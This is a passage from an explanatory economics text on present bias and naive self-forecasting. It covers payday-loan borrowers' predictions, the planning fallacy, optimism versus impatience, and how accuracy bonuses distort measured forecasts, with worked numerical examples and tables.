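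On average, borrowers put their chance of borrowing again at 70 percent. Among those randomly assigned to receive no reward, 74 percent borrowed again. Newer customers, who had taken out three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months and made up roughly a quarter of the sample, underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points. The other three quarters were right on average, perhaps because they had learned from their past borrowing.

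Before releasing these results, Allcott and colleagues asked 103 experts to predict them. About two thirds were university economists, and the rest included regulators, congressional staff and think tank researchers. The team told the experts that about 70 percent of borrowers borrow again and asked what the average borrower would forecast. The average answer was 40 percent, so the experts expected an error of 30 points, larger than even the newest customers made.

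Borrowers predicted whether they would borrow again within eight weeks, not how many times, so their answers show only partly how well they know themselves. A borrower can be sure that she will need one more loan and still be wrong to think it will be the last.

### What is a bonus for staying out of debt worth?

Borrowers who aren't present-biased can also foresee their behavior accurately. To find out whether borrowers thought they were present-biased, Allcott and colleagues adapted the method that Carrera's team had used with gym members. They asked each borrower to choose between a $100 bonus for taking out no payday loan for eight weeks and various guaranteed sums, all payable within about 12 weeks. The computer carried out one of these choices for a small random group, so everyone had a reason to answer truthfully.

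Borrowers expected a 50 percent chance of borrowing again with the $100 bonus, compared with 70 percent without it, so they expected to collect $50 on average. A time-consistent person would value the bonus at less than that, because to collect it she would sometimes have to give up a loan she wanted. Such a loan could be worth anywhere from almost nothing to nearly $100 to her, or about $50 on average. She expects to give one up 20 percent of the time, so she subtracts $10 and values the bonus at about $40.

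Borrowers valued the bonus for avoiding payday debt at $52, which was $12 above the time-consistent value. That $12 probably understates how much they wanted help to borrow less, because they disliked risk. They valued a coin toss for $100 at only $42, although it required no effort and offered about the same odds as they gave themselves of earning the bonus. When asked directly, 54 percent said they would very much like extra motivation to avoid payday debt, and only 10 percent said they would not like it at all.

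The wording of the survey may have encouraged this. It described the bonus as giving "extra motivation to stay debt-free", though it also described the guaranteed money as avoiding pressure. Borrowers also badly misjudged the bonus's effect. Of those who could earn it, 70 percent borrowed again, only about 4 percentage points fewer than without it. Some may have forgotten the offer. Even among those who earned the $100 and received a gift card for it, only 44 percent claimed the money. Borrowers had learned to predict their usual behavior, but they could not predict how they would respond to a new incentive.

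### From the bonus to β and β̂

A simplified version of Allcott and colleagues' calculation, which ignores risk aversion, shows how these answers become estimates. Borrowers expected a $100 bonus to reduce their chance of borrowing by 20 points, or $5 for each point. They underestimated their borrowing by 4 points, so they made the same mistake as someone who had misjudged the cost of a new loan by $20. The new loan means owing $426 later. If a borrower counts this debt as β × 426 on the day, but her forecast would have been right only if she had expected to count it as β̂ × 406, then

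β/β̂ = 406/426 ≈ 0.95

To find β̂, suppose the bonus prevents a loan. On the day, the borrower expects to count only the fraction β̂ of what the loan would cost her later. This cost is the $426 debt plus the bonus she would forgo, which enters the formula as $50, the midpoint between no bonus and the full $100. In advance she cares about the whole $476, so she gains (1 − β̂) × 476 when the bonus stops her. She expects this to happen 20 percent of the time, and she values it at $12:

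0.2 × (1 − β̂) × 476 = 12

This gives a β̂ of about 0.87, and therefore a β of about 0.83. Allowing for risk aversion lowers both figures.

| Borrowers | β | β̂ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.74 to 0.83 | 0.76 to 0.87 |
| Three or fewer loans in six months | 0.70 to 0.73 | 0.78 to 0.92 |
| Four or more loans in six months | 0.75 to 0.86 | 0.75 to 0.86 |

By these estimates, the average borrower foresees between 75 and 90 percent of her present bias, compared with about 36 percent for Carrera's gym members. The newest payday borrowers foresee between 30 and 73 percent.

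The estimates are sensitive to how honestly people described the effect of the bonus. If they expected it to reduce their borrowing by 10 points but said 20 to please the researchers, the same arithmetic gives a β̂ of about 0.64 and a β of about 0.58. Borrowers would then be much more present-biased, but they would still foresee most of their bias. The forecasts also cannot show why the newer customers were wrong. Someone who underestimates next month's car repair bill makes the same forecasting error as someone who overestimates their future patience. Similarly, people could overpredict their gym visits because they overestimate their free time.

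The new and experienced borrowers were different people, so experience may not be the only reason their predictions differed in accuracy. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for income, credit score and loan size, but they did not follow anyone from her first loan onwards. Some of the least patient customers may have stopped borrowing after it went badly, which would leave customers who predict their borrowing more accurately.

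### Why did other studies reach different conclusions?

An earlier survey also found that many borrowers could predict how long they would be in debt. Mann (2013), in *Assessing the Optimism of Payday Loan Borrowers*, asked people taking out a loan how long they would take to be finally free of payday debt, and compared their answers with the lenders' records. About 60 percent were right, to within three days according to Allcott and colleagues. Mann rejected the view that nearly all long-term use of these loans results from lenders' misrepresentation or borrowers' self-deception.

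That conclusion is modest because two in five borrowers were wrong, and Mann did not formally test whether their errors leaned towards optimism. His question about how long the debt would last is more relevant to naivete than a question about one more loan. But he surveyed only people who had not borrowed in the previous 30 days, so his results may not apply to those who borrow every payday.

Skiba and Tobacman (2008), in *Payday Loans, Uncertainty, and Discounting*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion without surveying borrowers. They used the records of a Texas lender that charged 18 percent for a loan, and focused on 51,636 borrowers paid every two weeks. Just over half of them bounced a check within a year of their first loan, which the researchers counted as a default, and the lender wrote off loans to about 30 percent. Before defaulting, the typical defaulter had paid fees on about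 five loans, which added up to 90 percent of what she first borrowed.

A borrower who will eventually default is better off defaulting early and saving the fees. Suppose she owes $300, the fee is $54, and defaulting would cost her $200 in bank charges, shame and calls from the lender. If she gives future costs half the weight of present ones (β = 0.5), waiting until next payday feels like 54 + 0.5 × 200 = $154, which is less than $200, so she waits. If she is naive, she expects to default next time but then waits again. After five paydays she has paid $270 in fees and still faces the $200. A sophisticated borrower would see that waiting three paydays feels like 54 + 0.5 × (108 + 200) = $208, so she would not wait that long. She might even welcome default as a commitment device, because it shuts her out of further payday loans.

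Skiba and Tobacman fitted several versions of the β-δ model to the records. The versions with naive borrowers fit best, with a β of about 0.5 and a β̂ between 0.9 and slightly above 1. A version without present bias could match the records only if borrowers discounted each two weeks by about 18 percent, which would mean they cared almost nothing about the following year. But every version failed a statistical test of fit, and Skiba and Tobacman call their evidence suggestive.

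The two studies differ most in how they measure borrowers' beliefs. Skiba and Tobacman infer them from when people default, while Allcott and colleagues use direct forecasts from borrowers in Indiana. Allcott and colleagues cite a proof by Heidhues and Strack that neither β nor β̂ can be identified from timing alone. A time-consistent person might renew repeatedly because she has a small chance of a large payment, such as a bonus at work, and default when it fails to arrive. Her record would look just like a naive person's. Direct forecasts avoid this problem, so the Indiana study provides stronger evidence of what people believe.

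The studies also looked at different borrowers and different mistakes. The Texas records begin with each person's first loan, which is when borrowers are most naive, the Indiana results suggest. The average person in the Indiana sample, by contrast, had taken out more than five loans in six months. A borrower may also correctly predict another loan within eight weeks without foreseeing that she will eventually default. In 2017, 3 percent of the Indiana lender's loans nationwide ended in default, but 16 percent of unbroken sequences of loans did.

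In *Time to Repay or Time to Delay?*, Carter, Liu and colleagues (2020) also found that people put off repaying when they have more time. They studied states whose laws give some borrowers an extra pay cycle at no extra charge. These borrowers repaid in much the same pattern, a few weeks later, whereas people who were only temporarily short of money should have used the time to save and so needed fewer renewals. Present bias could produce this delay whether or not borrowers foresaw it.

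### How lenders can exploit a small mistake

*Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2010) shows that when borrowers foresee most of their present bias, the harm the remaining error can do depends on the contract. In its model, a borrower takes out a loan and later chooses between repayment plans that the lender set at the start.

Suppose repaying quickly hurts by 100 next month, and repaying slowly hurts by 140 the month after. The borrower's β is 0.7, but she believes it is 0.72. When she signs, she expects repaying slowly to feel like 0.72 × 140 = 100.8 next month, so she expects to repay quickly and judges the loan on that basis. Next month, repaying slowly feels like 0.7 × 140 = 98, so she does, and bears 140 instead of 100.

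A more accurate belief would not help her much. If she believed her β was 0.701, the lender could set the cost of the slow plan at 142.8 and she would make the same mistake. The loss disappears only if she is fully sophisticated. Because she expects the loan to be cheap, she also borrows too much, even when the money is for something she will enjoy later. Competition does not protect her, since lenders attract customers with good terms for quick repayment and recover the money from those who fall behind. Someone who underestimates her self-control loses nothing in the model.

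Heidhues and Kőszegi see this pattern in credit cards. Many cards charge no interest if the customer pays the whole balance on time, but charge interest on all her purchases if she carries over a single dollar. They propose requiring lenders to let borrowers postpone a small part of a repayment for a proportionately small charge. A borrower who slightly misjudges her own present bias would then postpone only slightly more than she planned. American rules moved in this direction in 2008 and 2009 by restricting penalties on mortgages and credit cards. Opponents warned that lenders would offer less credit. The model also predicts this, but in the model borrowers benefit because they had been borrowing too much.

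Kuchler and Pagel (2019), in *Sticking to Your Plan*, used income and spending records to separate sophisticated cardholders from naive ones, and concluded that present bias contributes substantially to households' failure to pay down their card debt.

Payday loans fit the model less well. Lenders post the fee, and it is roughly proportional to the amount, so a borrower who renews half her loan pays about half the fee. Allcott and colleagues also object that small errors have such large effects only if the borrower knows in advance how painful each repayment will be, and some paydays are much easier than others. On a very good or very bad payday she makes the same choice whatever her exact β, so a small error changes what she does only when the decision is close.

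Allcott and colleagues use this to put a rough limit on the harm. If borrowers have a 75 percent chance of renewing each time, a β of 0.70 raises the total cost of repaying, including hardship, by at most 29 percent. A new borrower who believes her β is 0.78 expects an increase of 20 percent, so she underestimates the total by about 7 percent. This assumes that she soon learns her true β. If she never did, their formula for lasting naivete would put the error at about 19 percent.

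### Would banning or limiting the loans help?

Allcott and colleagues then simulated the effects of common regulations. The table gives each regulation's effect on borrowers, judged by their long-run preferences, as a percentage of what a time-consistent person gains from payday loans of up to $500. Each range covers two assumptions about how strongly the price of a loan affects how much people borrow.

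| Rule | With the estimated β and β̂ | With the β and β̂ that experts expected |
|---|---|---|
| Loans of up to $500 | 89 to 96 | 47 to 81 |
| Loans of up to $400 | 80 to 89 | 47 to 76 |
| Loans of up to $500, with a limit on repeat borrowing | 93 to 97 | 88 to 96 |
| Ban that drives people to loans with a 25 percent fee | 75 to 90 | 26 to 72 |

A ban that left people with no expensive credit would remove the whole gain. A limit on repeat borrowing helps because it makes people repay sooner, as they would have wanted in advance, and it barely harms time-consistent borrowers. It helps far more if borrowers are as naive as the experts believed. But the experts' figures imply that people renew 91 percent of the time, which is more often than they actually do.

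In these simulations, present-biased borrowers renew their loans often even when they foresee doing so. A time-consistent borrower renews 42 percent of the time and repays $488 in total on a loan of about $400. With a β of 0.74, a fully sophisticated borrower renews 76 percent of the time and repays $592, and a fully naive one renews 85 percent of the time and repays $724. Present bias adds $104 to what a borrower repays even if she foresees it, and complete naivete adds another $132. The loss in well-being is smaller than one would expect from the extra fees, partly because a borrower who renews can wait for a payday when repaying is easier.

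The simulations make simplifying assumptions that could affect their conclusions. They treat each run of loans separately, so they would not show whether a limit only broke one long run into several short ones. They assume that borrowers know about cheaper credit, though researchers disagree about how much of it payday borrowers have. They also use average values of β and β̂. When Allcott and colleagues instead assumed that half of borrowers are time-consistent and the other half have a much stronger present bias, the gain from loans of up to $500 fell to between 76 and 91 percent, and a limit on repeat borrowing became more valuable.

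Eighteen American states effectively ban payday lending, but far fewer have limits long enough to interrupt repeat borrowing. A federal rule of 2017 would have required a 30-day break after three loans in a row, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau later withdrew part of the rule. In the Indiana survey, 90 percent of borrowers wanted at least some extra motivation to avoid payday debt, but more borrowers thought a law against borrowing more than three paydays in a row would hurt them than thought it would help.

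## Are people late because they misjudge the task or themselves?

A student who hands in a report a week late may be present-biased and naive about it. Or she may have expected the report to take 20 hours when it took 40, a mistake unrelated to impatience. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Intuitive Prediction*, called this mistake the planning fallacy. People underestimate how long their own task will take even though they know that similar tasks took longer. Their examples were scientists and writers, who keep making optimistic schedules after years of missing them.

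### Why people underestimate their own tasks

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their honours theses. The average prediction was 33.9 days and the average student took 55.5. About three in ten finished by the day they had predicted. The researchers also asked how long the thesis would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could. The average answer, 48.6 days, was still a week too short.

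Kahneman and Tversky thought that people make such errors because they imagine one plausible way the work could go and ignore how long similar work has taken. Kahneman later called the imagined story the inside view and the record of similar cases the outside view. Buehler and his co-authors had students think aloud while predicting, and they talked mostly about their plans and rarely about past assignments. When the researchers had students recall earlier assignments and explain how they related to the current one, the optimism disappeared.

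Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie (2005), in *Underestimating the Duration of Future Events*, argued instead that people do consult their memories, but remember past tasks as shorter than they were. In the research they reviewed, people underestimated how long tasks had taken as well as how long tasks would take. Both explanations can be true, but they suggest different remedies. A reason to think about past tasks would help someone who ignores them, but someone who misremembers how long they took needs a written record.

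Their review also covered how long people expect to wait in line for gas. Nobody can procrastinate in a queue, so present bias cannot explain optimism there. Present bias could explain much of the delay with the theses, because Buehler and his co-authors compared predicted and actual completion dates. Those dates don't show whether a student took 55 days because the thesis was long or because she did not open the file for three weeks.

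### Three ways to be a week late

Suppose that on the last Friday in February, a woman plans a report. She thinks it needs 20 hours, that she will have four free hours each working day, and that she will start on Monday 2 March. So she expects to finish on Friday 6 March, but she finishes on Friday 13 March. A mistake about the hours needed, her free time or her start date could each explain the delay.

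| What she got wrong | Hours the report needs | Free hours a day | Day she starts | Day she finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (her plan) | 20 | 4 | 2 March | 6 March |
| The task | 40 | 4 | 2 March | 13 March |
| Her free time | 20 | 2 | 2 March | 13 March |
| Her willingness to start | 20 | 4 | 9 March | 13 March |

Smaller mistakes can also combine to produce the same finish date. She still finishes on the 13th if the report needs 24 hours, she has three free hours a day and she starts on Wednesday 4 March.

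If she misjudged the task, a log of her working hours would show 40 hours instead of 20. If she worked only 20, the day she started helps to separate the other two mistakes. But a late start counts as a lapse only if she had planned to start earlier. If the deadline had been 13 March, someone who expected 20 hours of work could sensibly have planned to start on the 9th, and would then have finished a week late because the report needed 40.

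Free time is harder to observe than hours worked. A diary may show that she spent the first week answering email, but not whether the email was urgent or a way of avoiding the report.

Her forecasts for other people can also help show which mistake she is making. Suppose she predicts when a colleague who starts on 2 March and has four free hours a day will finish the same report. If she underestimates how long the report takes, she will wrongly say 6 March for him too. If she is wrong only about her own free time or willingness, her forecast for him will be right. Fedyk's students expected to hand in their work much earlier than their classmates. They had evidently not just misjudged the assignment, because that mistake would have affected both forecasts.

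She could also be offered $50 on the spot for starting on 2 March. If she misjudged the task or her free time, she would have started that day anyway, so the money would not make her finish sooner. If she would otherwise have put off starting, the money gives her an immediate reason to begin, and she could finish on the 6th.

### Misjudging how tiring the work will be

A person can know how long a task takes and have no present bias, yet still do less than she planned because she did not foresee how tired she would get. *Projection Bias in Effort Choices* (2021) uses the example of Anna, a student with an exam the next day. Anna has projection bias, so when she imagines how she will feel later, she gives half the weight to how she feels now.

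Suppose each hour of study is worth 6 units to Anna, and the unpleasantness of studying starts at zero and rises by one unit per hour. She should stop after six hours. While she is fresh, she imagines the unpleasantness growing half as fast as it will, so she plans to study for 12 hours. Three hours in, she cuts the plan to nine, and she stops at six. An experimenter who compared her plan with how long she studied could easily mistake her for present-biased.

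Anna studies for exactly the right time because she needs to know only how tired she is now. Her forecast of how tired she will be hurts her when another decision depends on it. Suppose she gets a reward only if she completes a ten-hour project that takes 50 units of effort. At the start, she expects it to take 25. If the reward is worth 40 units of effort to her, she begins, keeps expecting the rest to be worth doing, and finishes 10 units worse off. If the reward is worth 30, she begins but gives up after a little over an hour and gets nothing.

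### When optimism and present bias lead to the same choices

*Why Do We Procrastinate?* (Breig, Gibson and Shrader, 2020) models a person who divides tasks between two days, when she will also have other demands on her time. The burden of each day rises with the square of her total load that day. In this model, optimism and present bias can produce identical behavior.

On Monday morning, two women each have ten tasks to divide between that evening and Wednesday evening, and both plan to do five on each. One has a β of two thirds and correctly expects other demands equal to five tasks on each day. On Monday evening she works until Monday's total load is two thirds of Wednesday's. She does three tasks, for a load of 8 on Monday and 12 on Wednesday.

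The other woman has no present bias but is optimistic, and she expects other demands equal to only one task on each day. On Monday she discovers that they equal five. She still expects Wednesday to be quiet, so she does three tasks on Monday to even out the two days, for a load of 8 on Monday and an expected load of 8 on Wednesday. Wednesday's other demands will also be higher than she expects.

Both women planned five tasks, did three and left seven. Economists call two explanations observationally equivalent if the available data would look the same under either. Browning and Tobacman made a similar argument about discounting and optimism in a 2015 working paper, as Breig and colleagues note. The equivalence holds for records of what people chose, but a researcher could tell the two women apart by asking them on Monday morning how busy they would be.

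People can look impatient even when their forecasts are unbiased. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) describes a perfectly patient person whose impressions of distant events are unreliable. Because she knows this, she sensibly moves her estimate of each event toward what such events are usually worth. Suppose a holiday would give her 10 units of pleasure, and events in general average zero. If she gives her impression only half weight, she acts as though the holiday were worth 5. If her impressions get less reliable in proportion to how far away events are, her valuations follow the hyperbolic curve that psychologists use to describe impatience. She may reverse her plans as an event gets closer and her impression of it improves, but she doesn't want to commit herself in advance, because she will know more later.

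### An experiment with reminders

Breig and colleagues used reminders of past behavior to separate optimism from present bias. Suppose each of the two women learns that she put off two tasks last Monday. The present-biased woman may realise that her β is lower than she had thought, but she will again do three tasks on Monday evening because her choice depends on her β, not her belief about it. The optimist learns that Mondays are busy. If she now expects demands of five tasks on Monday, and still one on Wednesday, she plans three tasks for Monday and does three. A reminder should therefore reduce procrastination only if optimism caused it. It should also make a naive present-biased person want commitment more, because she now expects to procrastinate. The model makes no clear prediction about whether it would do the same for the optimist.

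This reasoning works because Monday evening's decision was the last one. If participants could have postponed Wednesday's tasks again, a present-biased person who had become more aware of the bias might have done more on Monday, as the sophisticated person does in the four Saturdays example.

The experiment lasted two weeks, and the main analysis covers 209 undergraduates. Each Monday morning they divided ten tasks between that evening and Wednesday evening. Each task was to move 19 on-screen sliders to given positions, which took the median participant 80 seconds. On Monday evening they divided the tasks again. The computer normally followed the morning choice one time in five, but participants could commit themselves by raising this to four times in five. They could accept extra tasks to get this commitment or to avoid it.

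On the second Monday, 109 randomly chosen participants saw a neutral report of how they had divided the tasks the week before. The report also compared their predicted bedtimes with those they later reported, and included a question about why a person's choices might change during the day. The other 100 received no report.

In the group without reports, people put off an average of 0.33 more tasks in the second week for each task they had put off in the first. The report reduced this association by 0.41, to about zero. It also raised demand for commitment by 0.44 tasks for each task a person had put off. Breig and colleagues conclude that present bias is probably one cause of procrastination but cannot be the only one. The reduction in procrastination was 55 percent larger among people who had expected an unusually quiet day, which is consistent with the report correcting their optimism.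 The rise in demand for commitment was about twice as large among people who had said they did not procrastinate.

To estimate how common each cause was, the researchers took every participant who had changed her plan in the first week and then received a report, and matched her with a similar person who received none. They counted her as optimistic if her procrastination then fell more than her match's, and as present-biased if her demand for commitment rose more.

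| How participants responded to the report, compared with their match | Share |
|---|---|
| Put off less work (optimism) | 39% |
| Wanted more commitment (present bias) | 25% |
| Both | 21% |
| Neither | 15% |

These shares are rough. Only about 30 percent of participants changed their plan in the first week, half by putting work off and half by bringing it forward, so the table describes around 33 people. Chance differences between two matched people could move someone from one row to another. The main result on procrastination is also only just statistically significant (p ≈ 0.044).

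On average, participants put off almost no work in the first week, whereas those in *Working Over Time* cut the current day's work by about 9 percent. An experiment with so little procrastination is weak evidence of how much of it optimism causes elsewhere.

The commitment result is also hard to interpret. In the example with two women, the present-biased one would do only about a fifth of an extra task each evening to bind herself, even if she foresaw her lapse perfectly. Yet in the first week, 28 percent of participants would do at least one extra task for commitment, and 22 percent would do at least one to avoid it. Some were probably confused or had other motives, like the gym members who accepted contracts to go both more and less often. That would not explain why the report changed demand for commitment, but it makes demand a poor measure of how present-biased people thought they were.

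Another worry is that the report embarrassed people into behaving consistently. Breig and colleagues found no sign that it made people more likely to stick to their morning choice in general, or that people responded more strongly when the news about tasks and bedtimes pointed the same way. The estimated effect on morning plans was imprecise, but about 70 percent as large as the effect on procrastination. People who saw the report seem to have reduced their procrastination more by planning less for Monday than by forcing themselves to do more that night, which fits optimism better than embarrassment.

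Participants also went to bed an average of 38 minutes later than they had predicted. The report reduced the chance of missing the predicted bedtime by 13 percentage points, although participants earned nothing for accurate predictions. They may have gone to bed earlier or predicted more realistically.

If optimism is part of the problem, a person needs information as well as a deadline. In a working paper last revised in August 2020, Breig and colleagues suggest that planners and fitness trackers sell because they show people how their plans turned out. A deadline does not help someone who misjudges the work, as the alphabetizing students found.

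### Optimism as something people enjoy

Kahneman and Tversky treated the planning fallacy as an error of reasoning. Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker (2016), in *Optimal Time-Inconsistent Beliefs*, suggest that people are optimistic because optimism makes them happier. A person who believes a job will be easy does not dread it, but she does too little at the start and has more left to do at the end.

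Suppose a worker has two days to do a job that will take 16 hours, and the unpleasantness of a day's work is half the square of the hours worked. On the first day she does half the hours she thinks the job will take, and on the second she has to do the rest.

| Hours she believes the job needs | Hours on day 1 | Hours on day 2 | Total unpleasantness | What she expects day 2 to feel like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
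| 16 | 8 | 8 | 64 | 32 |
| 14 | 7 | 9 | 65 | 24.5 |
| 12 | 6 | 10 | 68 | 18 |
| 10 | 5 | 11 | 73 | 12.5 |

Underestimating the job by two hours adds 1 unit of unpleasantness and removes 7.5 units of dread. Underestimating it by another two hours adds 3 and removes 6.5, and two more after that add 5 and remove 5.5. How optimistic she should be depends on how much dread matters to her, but some optimism is always better than none because the first small error adds almost no unpleasantness. Brunnermeier and colleagues call such beliefs optimal because they maximize the person's well-being over all the days, judged by how the job will actually turn out.

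Before day 1, the person has nothing to decide, so an overly optimistic belief does her no harm, and she is at her most optimistic. On day 1, her belief determines how much she does, and she becomes more realistic. This agrees with a 1993 study by Gilovich and co-authors, in which people grew less confident about their performance as it drew near.

If a deadline requires her to do at least seven hours on day 1, believing that day 2 will be easy no longer makes her slack off, so she can enjoy the belief with little harm. Brunnermeier and colleagues predict that people will therefore set themselves deadlines, and will then become more optimistic as the work approaches. They also predict that people will choose looser deadlines than the ones that would spread the work best. The person in their model has no present bias. She wants to restrict herself only because she knows that her beliefs will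 change.

The two accounts of optimism disagree about commitment. Breig and colleagues expect that someone whose only problem is optimism won't pay for commitment, because she doesn't know she is too optimistic. Brunnermeier and colleagues assume that she knows what she will believe at each date and plans accordingly. If Brunnermeier and colleagues are right, even someone who pays for a deadline and needs it may not be present-biased.

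It seems odd that someone could know her future beliefs so well and still hold them. Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest that people may be naturally optimistic and think harder when mistakes would be serious, or that evolution may have favoured the habit. They do not claim that people choose their beliefs deliberately. *Wishful Thinking* (Caplin and Leahy, 2019) models people who enjoy their beliefs and so interpret new information optimistically. This too can lead to procrastination, and in some versions of the model people regard their own reasoning as perfectly sound.

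### Can researchers tell pleasant beliefs from present bias?

Decisions with an immediate reward are one way to test whether people misjudge the task or themselves. Brunnermeier and colleagues discuss an entrepreneur who can invest now or wait for a possibly larger payoff, but a competitor may get there first. Present bias makes her invest too early, whereas optimism about the payoff makes her wait too long, so she may set herself a deadline for investing.

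Bonuses offer another way to test whether people misjudge the task. In Brunnermeier and colleagues' model, a bonus for finishing quickly makes people more optimistic about how long a task will take, while a bonus for an accurate prediction makes them less optimistic and leads them to spread the work better. In the usual β-δ model, people already estimate the work correctly, so neither bonus should change their estimate. Brunnermeier and colleagues cite 1997 experiments by Byram and by Buehler and co-authors in which bonuses shifted predictions in the directions their model predicts.

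Augenblick and Rabin, and later Fedyk, found no such effect from an accuracy bonus. But their participants predicted how many short, familiar tasks they would choose to do, so they were unlikely to misjudge how long each task would take. These results are therefore stronger evidence against wishful thinking about one's own patience than against wishful thinking about the work.

*Motivated Procrastination* (2024) reports a more direct test. Participants worked for four weeks on a tedious task without knowing its length, and the researchers varied how much room they had to persuade themselves that little work remained. People with more room became more optimistic and put off more of the work. The researchers trace this to selective memory, which adds a motive to the memory account of the planning fallacy. People may remember less work than there was because it is pleasant to expect less.

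Brunnermeier and colleagues cited Ariely and Wertenbroch to support their theory's prediction that deadlines people choose themselves improve their work less than deadlines set by others. Hyndman and Bisin's 2025 replication weakens that support because it did not find the difference, although most of its participants did set early deadlines, as the theory predicts. Fedyk's 2025 article reports a link between naivete and optimism that fits the theory better, but the link cannot show whether people were hopeful because it felt good or because they had forgotten what their weeks are usually like.

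## Is an optimistic self-forecast a belief or an aspiration?

A woman who tells a researcher "I will go to the gym three times a week" may be saying what she expects to do, or she may be stating an intention, naming a goal or trying to make a good impression. If she privately expects to go once a week, her stated forecast is optimistic, but she is not naive in the sense of the β-δ model, because β̂ describes what a person believes.

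Mistaking an aspiration for a belief can make a fully sophisticated person look fully naive. Suppose the woman in the earlier example, who would choose 40 tasks in advance but only 32 on the day, knows this about herself. If she predicts 32, the researcher correctly concludes that her β̂ is 0.8. If she thinks the question is about what she intends to do, she says 40, and the researcher wrongly concludes that her β̂ is 1.

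Psychologists have studied intentions separately from predictions. Sheeran and Webb (2016) define a goal intention as an instruction to oneself to achieve an outcome, such as finishing a paper, and a behavioural intention as an instruction to oneself to take a specific action towards it, such as working on the paper on Monday morning. A person can give herself either instruction while doubting that she will follow it.

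Intentions still partly predict what people will do. Prestwich et al. (2015) describe a review by Sheeran that covered 422 studies and 82,107 people, in which intentions accounted for 28 percent of the variation in behaviour (a correlation of about 0.53). But in 47 experiments that changed people's intentions, a medium-to-large change in intention led to only a small-to-medium change in behaviour. Someone who forecasts her behaviour from her intentions will therefore be partly right, but will overestimate how much a burst of determination will change what she does.

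### Forecasts that follow intentions

Koehler and Poon proposed in 2006 that people do forecast this way, starting from how strongly they intend to do something now and adjusting too little for whatever might get in the way. Poon, Koehler and Buehler (2014) summarise the earlier experiments in *On the psychology of self-prediction*. In the first, university students predicted whether they would give blood at a campus clinic about two weeks later. Only 20 percent gave blood, and the students' forecasts rose more steeply with the strength of their intentions than their donations did.

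In another experiment, people estimated how likely they were to take part in a later web survey for a student's research project. Some heard that their help was crucial, others that it would merely be useful. The first group reported stronger intentions and made higher forecasts, but was not much more likely to take part. Telling people that they would get a reminder just before the survey hardly changed their forecasts, but the reminder substantially raised participation.

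Poon and colleagues then studied projects people had chosen for themselves. They stopped shoppers leaving a hardware store with supplies for a home or garden project and asked how likely they were to finish it within 30 days. The 130 people they later reached had forecast 92 percent on average, and 75 percent said they had finished. Of the 87 who had been completely certain, 85 percent had finished. In a telephone survey, 266 people named a project or leisure activity they had not yet started and hoped to complete within three months. Their average forecast was 67 percent, but 31 percent succeeded.

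Poon and colleagues asked these people for both forecasts and intentions, and worded the questions to bring out the difference. The forecasts predicted the outcome better in both studies, though in the telephone survey the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Among the shoppers, the correlations were 0.36 for forecasts and 0.22 for intentions. People also took obstacles into account in their forecasts, but not in their statements of intention. So they could tell the two questions apart, and their forecasts were at least partly beliefs, not just reports of what they intended.

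The beliefs depended too much on intentions, however. In the telephone survey, each extra point on a ten-point scale of intention went with a forecast about 8 percentage points higher, but an actual chance of finishing only about 4 points higher. People who rated the likely obstacles before making their forecast were just as optimistic as those who rated them afterwards. In a third study, students who read a detailed list of things that might help or prevent them from giving blood agreed more readily that such things could affect them, but their forecasts stayed the same. Poon and colleagues conclude that people allow reasonably well for the obstacles they can foresee, but mistakenly treat a strong intention as a reliable sign of what they will do.

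Forecasting from one's intentions is close to naivete in the β-δ model, where a naive person also predicts her future choices from her present wishes. But the mistake is broader, because someone who relies on her intentions will overlook her forgetfulness as well as her impatience. A reminder doesn't make a survey more pleasant or its benefits more immediate, so the people it helped had probably forgotten the survey. An economist who measures β̂ from such a forecast may attribute both errors to the forecaster's overconfidence in her own patience.

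### Asking for the ideal first

If people confuse what they expect with what they hope for, asking about the hope separately might make their forecasts more realistic. *Unrealistically Optimistic Consumers* (Tanner and Carlson, 2009) proposes that people predicting their own behaviour start by assuming, without noticing, that they will behave ideally, and then look for evidence that fits. Their ordinary forecasts should therefore resemble their forecasts for an ideal world. If they answer for an ideal world first, they should notice that the real one is different and give a more realistic second answer.

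*Second, more realistic estimate can reduce planning and purchasing errors* (2009), a Duke University press release, says that people planned an average of 4.48 exercise sessions over two weeks and later reported 3.38. People who were first asked what they would do "in an ideal world" gave inflated answers, but their answers to the next question were significantly more realistic. Tanner's dissertation, *Unrealistically Optimistic Consumers* (2008), found across ten studies that these second answers also matched people's past behaviour more closely and better predicted their future behaviour.

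The improvement has two possible explanations. The first question may have corrected a mistaken belief. Or the person may have had a realistic belief all along, but would normally take the ordinary question as an invitation to state her goal. After stating her goal in answer to the first question, she would assume that the researcher now wants something else.

Tanner's evidence on spending suggests that optimistic self-forecasts are beliefs. People with over-optimistic forecasts seemed willing to pay more for products such as treadmills. Changing the question to reduce their optimism could also reduce what they would pay, which should not have happened if they had only been expressing a goal. Gym members who bought flat-fee contracts also acted as if they believed they would go often. Some people probably do answer with a goal, but those who spend money based on their forecasts usually believe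 them.

### What an accuracy bonus fixes, and what it spoils

Economists also address this problem by paying people for accurate forecasts. An accuracy bonus gives someone who expects to do 32 tasks a reason to say 32, even if 40 would sound better. Such incentives matter most when people are forecasting things under their control. Simmons and Massey (2012) note that people may overstate their optimism about these things because they think an optimistic forecast will motivate them.

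But the same control lets a person earn the bonus by changing her behaviour to fit the forecast. Suppose the woman in the example, whose β is 0.8, earns 40 cents a task, and each further task is one cent more unpleasant than the last. On the day, doing 40 tasks would feel 32 cents worse to her than stopping at 32. A later bonus of 50 cents feels like 40 cents, so if she has forecast 40 tasks she will do them all. A bonus of 20 cents feels like 16 cents, so she would do enough to meet a forecast of up to 37 tasks, but no higher.

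| Accuracy bonus | Sophisticated person forecasts | She does | Naive person forecasts | She does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, honest answers | 32 | 32 | 40 | 32 |
| 20 cents | 37 | 37 | 40 | 32 |
| 50 cents | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

With the 50-cent bonus, both women keep to their original plan, so the researcher sees no present bias and cannot tell them apart. With the 20-cent bonus, the sophisticated woman uses her forecast as a commitment device. Her forecast is honest and accurate, but it describes what she will do with a bonus, whereas the researcher wanted to know what she would do without one. She would also seem to have a β of about 0.93.

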